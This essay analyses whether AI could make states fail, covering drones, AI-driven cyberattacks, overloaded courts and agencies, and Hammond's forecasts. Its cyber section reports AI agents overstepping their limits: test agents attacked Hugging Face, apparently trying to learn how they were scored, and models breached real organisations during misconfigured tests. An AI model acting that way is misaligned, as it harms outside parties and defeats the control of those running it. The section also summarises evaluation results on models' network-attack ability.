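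The same limit applies to rebels who want to rule. Drones helped the Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, but they won because his army stopped fighting. The result was a change of regime, and the rebels then had to find people to run ministries and checkpoints. In Colombia, armed groups carried out at least 149 drone attacks in 2025, but the state still collects taxes and inaugurated a new elected president in 2026. The attacks there are concentrated in rural areas near coca fields and trafficking routes, where the state was weak before armed groups had drones. Existing state weakness therefore explains some of the link between drones and lost territory, because armed groups use drones in places where they could already operate.

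A group that only wants to keep the state out of a district needs far fewer people than one that wants to replace the state. Cheap autonomous weapons would suit such a group well, because they could make the district too dangerous for police, tax collectors and repair crews without anyone having to occupy it. On present evidence, the loss of particular districts is much more credible than the failure of a whole state. The state would fail only if such districts multiplied faster than the government could retake them, or if the attacks reached the capital and the government's forces would no longer defend it.

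## Cyberattacks and the loss of essential services

Unlike drones, which someone has to transport to the area, cyberattacks can reach every district of a country from abroad, and they could stop electricity, water, payments or hospitals. In the usual scenario, capable attack tools become common, many systems fail together, essential services stop, repair takes too long, and public order breaks down. But breaking into an office network doesn't by itself let attackers shut down a power station, and a day without power doesn't normally lead people to stop obeying the police.

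### How good the tools are

Before April 2026, no AI model had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

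The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. Power stations and waterworks depend on such equipment, so this result is more relevant to essential services. But both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI said after the April test that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

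AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's two Astra models later broke into, and did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives scores of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

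Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run company. It had automated protection but no security staff, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but it doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

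Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, examined GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on simulated network attacks but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Evasion is probably the skill that matters most against alert defenders, and on tasks that tested it, the model scored 52 per cent, barely higher than the 51 per cent of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

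### What has happened outside the tests

Attackers are already using AI, mostly against easy targets. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that combine AI models with ordinary hacking tools. The attackers exploit old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that some of the software is free to download and that the incidents have disrupted victims' operations.

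On 26 November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Its online platform for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days, but online pension and disability services were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

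The department brought in more than 1,000 extra staff to answer phones, and a minister asked people to call only in an emergency (HeadTopics, *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*). Officials said regular payments continued. However, some claimants reported missed or late payments (Bureau of AI, *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, 2026). An outage of the same length in the payment system itself would have been much more serious, since many claimants have little or no savings.

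The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the DWP hack AI-enabled. His office said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). The government hasn't said what the AI did, how the attackers got in or who they were, so the hack is weak evidence about AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. The Canadian attack affected a system for export permits, which exporters need but most people can do without for a while.

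AI agents have also broken into real organisations when their operators didn't intend it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber test attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems.

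AISI also had an incident in which agents acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The public accounts of these cases describe unauthorised access, clean-up work and interrupted research, but no loss of power, water, payments or medical care. The cases are still real examples of the unintended harm that is not counted in the proliferation argument's arithmetic.

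### Why many systems would fail together

Britain already deals with serious cyber incidents fairly often. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant ones in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Whether they overwhelm the people who respond depends on how many are under way at the same time:

**incidents under way at once = incidents per year × average length in years**

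If each incident lasted a week (an invented figure), 80 incidents a year would mean an average of 1.5 under way at any time. If AI raised the number of incidents tenfold, the average would be 15. If repair teams were then so stretched that each incident lasted four weeks, it would be 61. AI could therefore cause a crisis without making any single attack worse, but only if it produced attacks faster than it helped people repair the damage.

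Many systems can also fail together because they use the same product. In the autumn of 2026, hackers targeted software that supermarkets use across Europe, and several British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight. In June 2017, attackers used a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that wiped computers so thoroughly that their owners had to rebuild them. American and British officials blamed Russian military intelligence. The attack targeted Ukraine but also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

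Few attackers would want a whole country to stop working. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI will probably increase the speed and scale of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. Ransomware gangs lock files and demand money, so they need victims who can still pay. A hostile government might want to shut down a rival's services, but it risks retaliation and may prefer to save the attack for a war. The remaining possibilities are wartime attacks, attacks by the few people who want destruction for its own sake, and accidents on the scale of NotPetya.

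### How earlier failures ended

| Event | What stopped | How long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | No agreed figure |
| Attack on Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Power in part of Kyiv | About 1 hour | No agreed figure |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Computers in about 150 countries, with disruption at a third of England's hospital trusts | About a week in the English health service | £92 million for the health service |
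| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies and public bodies, above all in Ukraine | Days to weeks | $10 billion worldwide |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to more than a week | $5.4 billion for large American companies |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Power across mainland Spain and Portugal | Up to 16 hours | €1.6 billion for Spain |

The WannaCry figure comes from *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which cites Britain's health department. The cost estimates come from the White House for NotPetya, the insurer Parametrix for the CrowdStrike outage, and Spain's main employers' federation for the blackout. These organizations used different methods, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

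In Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand. WannaCry slowed within hours because a security researcher accidentally found a way to stop it spreading, and Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Maersk's staff kept much of the cargo moving by hand while the company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took about ten days.

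CrowdStrike, a security company, caused its outage by releasing a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines couldn't restart normally, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. About 97 per cent were working again within six days. The Iberian blackout was also an accident, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage rose out of control on the Spanish grid, and power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Engineers restarted the grid with help from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power.

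These recoveries were quick partly because nobody was trying to stop them. A determined attacker could strike again during the repairs, or hit the suppliers and communications that repair crews need. There is therefore good evidence that countries can recover from a single widespread failure, but much less evidence about how they would cope with a long campaign of attacks.

### When repairs take weeks

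Outages last longest when an attack damages equipment that is hard to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues point to power grid transformers, which can take years to replace. Cyberattacks have rarely broken machinery. The best-known case is the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. To keep a country without power for weeks, attackers would have to damage equipment at many sites, despite safety devices that often work independently of the main controls.

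*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge, models an attack of this kind. In the scenario, attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cut off power to 93 million people. Power returns to some areas within a day, but others wait for weeks. Ports close, water pumps stop and more people die. The estimated loss is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. Even if all of the larger loss fell in one year, it would be less than 6 per cent of American output at the time.

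In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion in the worst version. The larger loss is about 3 per cent of world output over the period, whereas Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is a fall in output of more than half for over a decade. These models are less useful for judging state failure than economic damage, because the modellers largely assume that the government keeps working.

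### From an outage to a political crisis

Spain sent out 30,000 police officers during the 2025 blackout, and the evening was mostly calm, though at least seven people died, some of them from generator fumes. Even a short blackout can cause disorder. In July 1977, New York lost power for about 25 hours during a heatwave and a financial crisis, and looters damaged more than 1,600 shops. In August 2003, a blackout across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario cut the city's power for about as long, but there was little looting, apparently because the city was less tense beforehand.

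Even longer outages have not destroyed a government's authority. After Hurricane Maria in September 2017, the last homes in Puerto Rico waited about eleven months for electricity, and researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths. Mass protests, fueled partly by anger over the hurricane, forced out the governor in 2019, but the tax office and police kept working. Ukraine's prime minister said in November 2022 that Russian missiles had disabled almost half of the country's energy system, yet the state kept fighting. Both places had a lot of outside help, which would be scarcer if many countries lost power at the same time. Ukrainians also had an obvious enemy to blame, while victims of an anonymous cyberattack might blame their own government.

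An attack on Costa Rica came closer to the definition of state failure because it disrupted the government's ability to collect revenue. In April 2022, a ransomware gang disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. Soon afterwards, another gang attacked the public health service. Officials went back to paper and manual workarounds, thousands of teachers went without full pay, and the main tax platform was down for about two months. The government lost money but kept control of the country.

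An attack might do more political damage if it interrupted the pay of soldiers and police officers, who, like the teachers, get their wages through computers. The Soviet and Somali states failed when the people with weapons stopped obeying the government. Most soldiers and police officers would probably tolerate one late payment, but if a government couldn't pay them for months, or reliably send them orders, local commanders would have a reason to look elsewhere for money and instructions. That would require a much longer failure than any in the table, and the paper fallback would have to fail too.

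A backup helps most when it doesn't share a fault with the system it protects. Suppose a service and its backup each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, both fail in one month in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a fault they share, both fail in about one month in 900.

In 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed all but one of Maersk's copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, because the copies were connected to one another. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it. In July 2022, a faulty change at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off over 12 million customers for about a day and took down the national debit-card network. Rogers' engineers struggled to coordinate the repair because they relied on the network they were repairing. A government that moves its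 phone lines, payments and emergency messages to one provider creates the same problem, whether an attack or an accident causes the outage.

### Whether AI will favour defenders

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run, for several reasons. Software companies earn money from new features, while the harm from flaws often falls on other people, so programmers spend too little time on security. He contrasts this with TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, which has had no new features since 1990 and is now almost free of bugs. If AI made programming nearly free, companies could have both new features and secure code. AI might also make it practical to prove mathematically that a complex program meets its specification.

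He adds that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so using both could be safer than using either alone. And if the same AI guards many systems, defenders could protect all of them by updating it. This could appeal to hospitals without security staff, but the CrowdStrike outage came from security software that many organizations shared. A shared AI guard would need slow, staged updates and a backup that didn't depend on it.

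Some evidence suggests that AI already helps defenders. AISI tried several frontier models on its own systems, and all found faults worth fixing. However, one basic commercial alarm system didn't flag any of the AI agent's activity as a security event, so an organisation relying on it might not notice a real attack. British officials are also testing frontier models on government systems. They caution in *When AI leaves the lab* that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real work, a caution that also applies to scores on attack tasks.

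Hendrycks and colleagues reply that infrastructure operators may leave known flaws unfixed for years or decades. A waterworks can't always stop its pumps to install an update, the company that wrote the software may have closed, and newer software may not work with the old machines. They agree that frequently updated programs such as Chrome can be more resilient. The NCSC's annual report supports their reply, describing old energy systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames underinvestment, or "tech on the cheap", for leaving such weaknesses open.

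The two sides disagree less if writing secure software is considered separately from installing it. Barak may well be right that AI will make new programs much safer. But Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry before the attack, and the attacks the NCSC saw in late 2026 exploited old weaknesses. Defenders already knew how to prevent these attacks, and AI agents can't do that work for them until someone gives the agents access to the equipment.

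One advantage of old equipment is that people can often run it by hand. Ukrainian crews restored power within hours of the 2015 cyberattack on the grid, partly because their substations still had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A utility that modernises can fix its software more easily, but it may lose those switches and skills unless it pays to keep them.

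## Governments overloaded, bypassed and replaced

Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*, published in three parts on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in August and September 2023, describes a state that fails because government offices receive more work than they can handle and people buy substitutes for what the offices no longer provide. After about twenty years, the national government has little left to run. No blackout, epidemic or war starts the process. Few other accounts of this kind are as detailed.

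### The x-ray glasses

The first FAI essay begins with a thought experiment. Everyone suddenly has access to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. Nobody has broken a lock, but a society designed around visible light no longer works properly. Hammond sees three ways it could respond:

- **Cultural evolution.** People get used to nudity and give up much of their privacy.
- **Mitigation and adaptation.** They wear lead underwear and rebuild their walls.
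- **Regulation and enforcement.** The government bans the glasses and inspects people's eyewear.

An informal agreement not to use the glasses wouldn't last, because each person gains by looking, whatever the others do. Hammond means the comparison with AI almost literally, since AI can already see people in a room by analyzing disturbances in its wifi signals.

A few people may determine which response society adopts. Hammond borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", by which a small group that won't compromise sets the rules for everyone. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, but many shared spaces ban peanuts. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and airline passengers have faced tighter security since. Hammond thinks the United States over-reacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following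 year.

In the proliferation argument, attackers do most of the damage. Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but thinks the reaction to it could still reshape society. More and more places would work like airports, with scanners at the entrance and rules that visitors must accept if they want to stay.

### Why states exist

Hammond's second FAI essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies employ people instead of buying every service on the market. Finding suppliers, bargaining with them and checking their work all cost money, and when these transaction costs are high, hiring staff and giving them orders is cheaper. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A factory and its neighbours could in principle agree on a price for its smoke, but a million neighbours can't negotiate, so the government taxes the factory instead. If AI agents could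 negotiate and enforce such deals for almost nothing, people would need the government less.

The theory can also predict a larger state. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US government between 1817 and 1905. As railways and the telegraph spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI also makes monitoring easier.

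Hammond nevertheless expects liberal governments to lose ground, partly because constitutions restrain governments more than companies. If AI became a near-perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American suspect from having to take the test, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. American law restricts lie detector tests at work, but he thinks nobody could enforce it. His other reason, on which much of his forecast depends, is that AI spreads faster through companies than through government offices.

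### Hammond's timetable

The third FAI essay assumes that the US government changes minimally or not at all, and works through the consequences.

| Period | What Hammond expects |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | AI produces most online content, simple AI agents leak onto the internet, platforms shut out bots, and businesses automate clerical work |
| 2028–2031 | AI matches people at most tasks, office jobs disappear, and AI lobbyists flood Congress with messages |
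| 2032–2035 | Regulators can't keep up, tax audits shrink, lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and private regulation begins |
| 2036–2039 | Robots spread, families leave public schools, neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance, and contractors run most federal functions |
| 2040s | Cities become company towns, and the United States is a failed state outside them |

Hammond expects the crucial period to be 2032–2035, when public agencies would face something like a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers send a website so many requests that it stops responding. Most of the requests to agencies would be lawful, though. AI accountants would run income through complicated partnerships, so the tax authority could audit only a tiny share of returns. Courts would have to sort cases by type, and commercial disputes would move to private AI arbitrators that could decide them in an afternoon. Shoppers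 would trust an AI-run rating more than a government inspector who comes once a year.

His model for this is Uber. In about five years, taxis' share of trips in cities such as New York fell from roughly 90 per cent to 10 per cent, and private platforms with their own ratings took over much of what a public commission had done. After a few years, New York's government regained a good deal of control over the market. The city council capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, and the commission later set minimum pay for their drivers.

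A country can also hand over a lot of work without failing. The United States already has more private security guards than police officers, and private arbitrators depend on public courts to make the loser pay. A failed state loses services, revenue and order. Hammond's account is convincing on services and plausible on revenue, but weak on order. In his scenario for the 2040s, the army still exists and obeys Washington. He doesn't explain who pays the soldiers after tax revenue has fallen, or why the government doesn't send the army against the militias that roam the countryside. In Somalia and the Soviet Union, the decisive step was a split over who commanded the armed forces, and his timetable doesn't include one.

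He expects some countries to become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, and others to become open societies with strong digital governments, like Estonia. His forecast that America fails assumes that it refuses to adapt.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* criticises speculative writing about human-level AI as "more liable to confuse smart people and lead them astray" than to guide public action. Hammond, however, gave dates, so readers can check his first stage.

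### The first stage so far

| Forecast for 2024–2027 | Evidence to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | About half of new web articles by late 2024, by one estimate | Partly right |
| Several AI agents leak and spread intelligent malware | Agents broke into real organisations, but no large self-spreading outbreak is public | Partly right |
| Open platforms restrict access to keep bots out | Many restrict AI crawlers, and some check that users are human | Mostly right |
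| Businesses automate clerical work, with an effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Wide use of AI, but for a small share of working hours in 2025 | Right on use, unproven on downsizing |

The estimate for articles comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that ran an AI detector over 65,000 of them. Graphite found little growth in AI's share after the middle of 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and articles are only part of what people see online. Hammond also predicted that this flood would break down "shared narratives", but that prediction is too vague to grade.

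He had the Morris worm in mind for the leaked agents. It infected about 6,000 computers in 1988, perhaps a tenth of the internet. The closest events are the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that came to light in July 2026, but those agents were operating in their developers' tests and hadn't escaped to run on other people's machines.

Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new websites in July 2025. Reddit said the same year that it would use outside services to check that some users were human. Companies also wanted to charge AI developers for their data, so bots were not the only reason for these measures. Hammond correctly predicted that news companies and Hollywood would be among the first to fight AI, but Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he published.

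This is a respectable record for a forecast from 2023, but it is weak evidence for the failed state at the end of that forecast, because a government can collect taxes and police its streets while half the articles online are synthetic. The forecasts about overloaded courts, agencies and auditors are much more relevant. Hammond expected those overloads in the 2030s, but one of them seems to have started early.

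### Courts

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them AI-written, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) starts from this episode because American federal courts can't stop accepting lawsuits, and only Congress can give them more permanent judges.

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. People without a lawyer had brought about 11 per cent of them for years, but brought 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 from before 2023, so false alarms seem to be rare. The table shows the yearly counts and some of the detector results from Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives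 Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

| Year | Federal suits by people without a lawyer | Sampled complaints with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | About 23,000 a year | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | No full-year count | 18% |

The growth is mostly in cases that depend on a well-organised story, such as civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, have barely increased. One would expect this pattern if chatbots were writing the complaints.

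Each self-represented case also produces more paperwork. By mid-2025, these cases were generating 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of cases had risen by about 80 per cent, which implies very roughly 40 per cent more entries per case. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten suit failed within a month. He tried again using ChatGPT and Claude and submitted 50 additional filings, and a clerk had to enter every one before the judge dismissed the case again.

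Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the chatbots at once, so there is no comparison group. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown that AI leads to suits that people wouldn't otherwise have brought. He points to rising consumer debt, and to the years around the Great Recession, when self-represented filings also grew. But that growth was nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, compared with 80 per cent this time, so debt may explain some of the recent rise but probably not most of it.

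*The New Pro Se* finds almost the same increase, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. It covers largely the same federal cases, so it is better evidence that the increase happened than of what caused it. Over 90 per cent of American civil cases go to state and local courts, where the evidence is patchier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of civil suits filed in two Californian counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. Lawyers add to the courts' workload too. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad It’s Threatening Courts'*, reports that three Florida appeal judges gave that warning while rebuking a family lawyer for scattershot AI arguments.

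Shah told the Washington Post that courts unable to manage the surge would more or less have to stop working, according to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*. By 2026 that had not happened, and average case length had not measurably increased. Outcomes had hardly changed either. Judges dismissed about 63 per cent of self-represented cases, compared with 60 per cent before AI, and these plaintiffs still won less than 1 per cent. The additional 18,500 suits a year work out at about 27 for each of the 677 federal district judgeships, or one a fortnight, which is a nuisance for busy judges but far from enough to paralyse the courts.

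Steady case lengths can be misleading, however, because queues tend to stay short until a system is almost full. Suppose an office can finish 100 cases a month. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random, the average time a case spends there is:

**time in months = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

With 80 arrivals a month, a case takes a day and a half on average. With 95 it takes six days, and with 99 it takes a month. At 110 the average never stabilizes, because the backlog grows by ten cases every month. A court could therefore appear to be working well a year before it was in serious trouble.

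But judges can also spend less time on hopeless cases. The judge in the Minnesota case ordered any further filings "shredded". Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts over a dozen recent employment suits in which judges warned or punished people for false AI citations. Such measures save the court time but make the process somewhat less fair, because a few of the people without lawyers have good cases. Judge Michael Scudder of a federal appeals court sees "great promise" in AI for people who can't afford a lawyer, and some of the new filings come from people who previously couldn't afford to go to court.

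### Comments, information requests, benefits and audits

There is less data on overload in other parts of government, and the best-known cases came before today's chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student with simple software. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments on a health-care proposal in Idaho, more than half of the total. People who tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance. Fake comments can make a consultation useless, but they don't have to stop an agency from making rules, because agencies don't count comments as votes.

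Freedom-of-information requests to the US government rose by about a quarter in the 2024 fiscal year, to 1.5 million, and the backlog grew by a third. Nobody has shown how much of these increases comes from AI, and many requests come from immigrants who want their own files.

In the spring of 2020, new American unemployment claims rose from just over 200,000 a week to more than six million, a surge many times larger than any AI has caused in the courts. Old computer systems at benefit offices crashed, and some people waited months for money. Government auditors later estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Still, no state government came close to failing. Congress could borrow to cover the costs, which would be harder if every office were overloaded for years.

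Tax audits have already become rarer for reasons other than AI. The share of individual returns audited by the Internal Revenue Service fell from 0.9 per cent for 2010 to 0.25 per cent for 2019, mainly because the agency lost staff and funding. Revenue held up because employers report wages and withhold tax from them, so Americans misreport only about 1 per cent of wage income. They misreport more than half of the income that nobody else reports to the government. The collapse in audits that Hammond describes would therefore do most damage if income moved from wages to business profits and capital, as he expects.

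### The narrow corridor

Hammond later made the argument in a more academic form in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. It builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. If the state is too strong, it becomes a despotic Leviathan that crushes dissent, and if it is too weak, it becomes an absent Leviathan that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. In his 2023 essays, Hammond used Switzerland as an example of balance and Afghanistan as an example of an absent Leviathan.

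AI could give a state too much control or too little. Bullock and colleagues explain this through legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how well a state can see what it governs. A state could use AI to check every camera feed and tax return, allowing "perfect enforcement" of laws written on the assumption that officials would overlook small offences. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla withdraw software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. But AI can also help people hide by building tangled financial structures or false identities, and billions of agents acting for their users could produce more activity than officials could follow. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race".

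The paper argues that the outcome depends largely on who adopts AI faster. If individuals and private groups do, the state becomes absent. If governments do and nobody restrains them, the state becomes despotic. This account is more balanced than Hammond's timetable but harder to prove wrong, since it fits both a stronger state and a weaker one. The paper doesn't measure how wide the corridor is or how close any country is to its edge. A state could also be despotic in some areas and absent in others, for example if it monitored protesters effectively while its courts took five years to settle a debt.

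### The printing press

Hammond's "null hypothesis" is that giving everyone powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as printing was. By his account, cheap print spread religious dissent and helped dissenters find each other, until England fell into civil war in 1642 and executed its king in 1649.

The timing is a problem for Hammond's argument, because Gutenberg was printing in Germany by about 1450, nearly two centuries before the English Civil War. Hammond answers that the number of printed works rose sharply only around the time of the war, but much of that rise followed the political crisis. The number of surviving English titles grew from under a thousand in 1640 to about four thousand in 1642, after Parliament had abolished the court that enforced censorship. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but Parliament tried to bring licensing back that year.

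The war also had causes that had little to do with printing. Charles I had governed without Parliament for 11 years and raised money by methods that many of his subjects thought illegal. He then tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, lost the resulting war with the Scots and had to call Parliament to pay for it. When Ireland rebelled in October 1641, the king and Parliament agreed that England needed an army, but Parliament wouldn't trust him to command it. That dispute, which pamphlets inflamed, led to the break between them.

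Printing by itself doesn't break up states. China had printed books by the ninth century, and its later dynasties used print to train and select officials.

The English state eventually grew stronger, which counts against the analogy as a story of state failure. Parliament introduced a new tax on everyday goods in 1643, in the middle of the war, and by the early eighteenth century the state was collecting roughly four times as large a share of national income as in the 1630s. Hammond accepts this and says that printing ultimately drove the consolidation of the nation-state. He is concerned with the period in between, which could be terrible for people living through it. He also expects the AI transition to be much faster, which would leave less time to adapt. If the analogy holds, it suggests decades of conflict followed by stronger governments, and gives little support to the prediction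 of a permanent patchwork of private cities.

### Governments have AI too

The main objection to Hammond is that governments can use the same tools, and also have laws, police and very large budgets. Bullock and colleagues mention a US government inventory, begun in 2023, of more than 1,000 federal uses of AI, including fraud detection and document processing. By the end of 2024 the count had passed 1,700. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI for a dollar, because companies badly want the government as a customer. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said in 2023 that it was using AI to help choose 75 of the largest partnerships for audit. Hammond expects this kind of structure to defeat the IRS.

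Governments can also put pressure on the companies. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by the Liechtenstein think tank ECAEF, argues that states are capturing firms whose technology has become critical, because they won't accept private control over anything that affects military power. It cites US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's announcement on 27 February 2026 that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. A government that can threaten a leading AI company in this way still has substantial power. But the dispute supports Hammond on one point, since the military couldn't build the tool itself.

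Hammond replies that buying AI is the easy part. In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, he gives the example of drug approval. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration may see that AI will speed up research, but the law requires a long series of human trials, so the agency can change only as fast as Congress changes the law. He says that most congressional offices he talks to use ChatGPT against their own rules, and that staff in the US health department can't share files with one another because their systems differ. As an earlier example of government failing to adapt, he notes that taxi commissions didn't build their own Uber. Companies that fail to adapt go bankrupt and others replace them, but there is only one federal government.

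Bullock and colleagues describe a case that supports him. A tax department used AI to find fake companies, and inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results. An inventory of 1,700 AI uses doesn't show how many changed what an agency gets done.

Hammond doesn't think failure is inevitable. In the podcast he says the United States has "refounded" itself before, under Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. In a February 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he still expected denial-of-service attacks on courts and regulators, but offered Estonia, where software can use government services directly, as a model.

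American institutions have also moved fast when they had to. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared an emergency, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised a new vaccine before the end of the year. Both were responding to an obvious disaster. Hammond's scenario might never produce one, because each year the courts would get only a little slower and the private alternatives only a little better. But his timetable leaves the United States about twenty years and several presidential elections to notice the decline, and it ends in a failed state only if every government in that time does almost nothing.

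## Loss of jobs, tax revenue and citizens' bargaining power

In Hammond's timetable, tax audits shrink because the tax authority can't keep up with what taxpayers do. But even a government with an excellent tax authority could lose a lot of revenue if AI did so much of the work that people earned far less. The worry about AI replacing workers has a fast version and a slow one. In the fast version, wages fall within a couple of years, borrowers default, and the government runs short of money just as millions of people need help, which could weaken the state. In the slow version, the government collects plenty of money from AI companies, but over decades it loses its reasons to care what its citizens want. This could leave the state stronger than before and its people much worse off.

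### A crisis dated 2028

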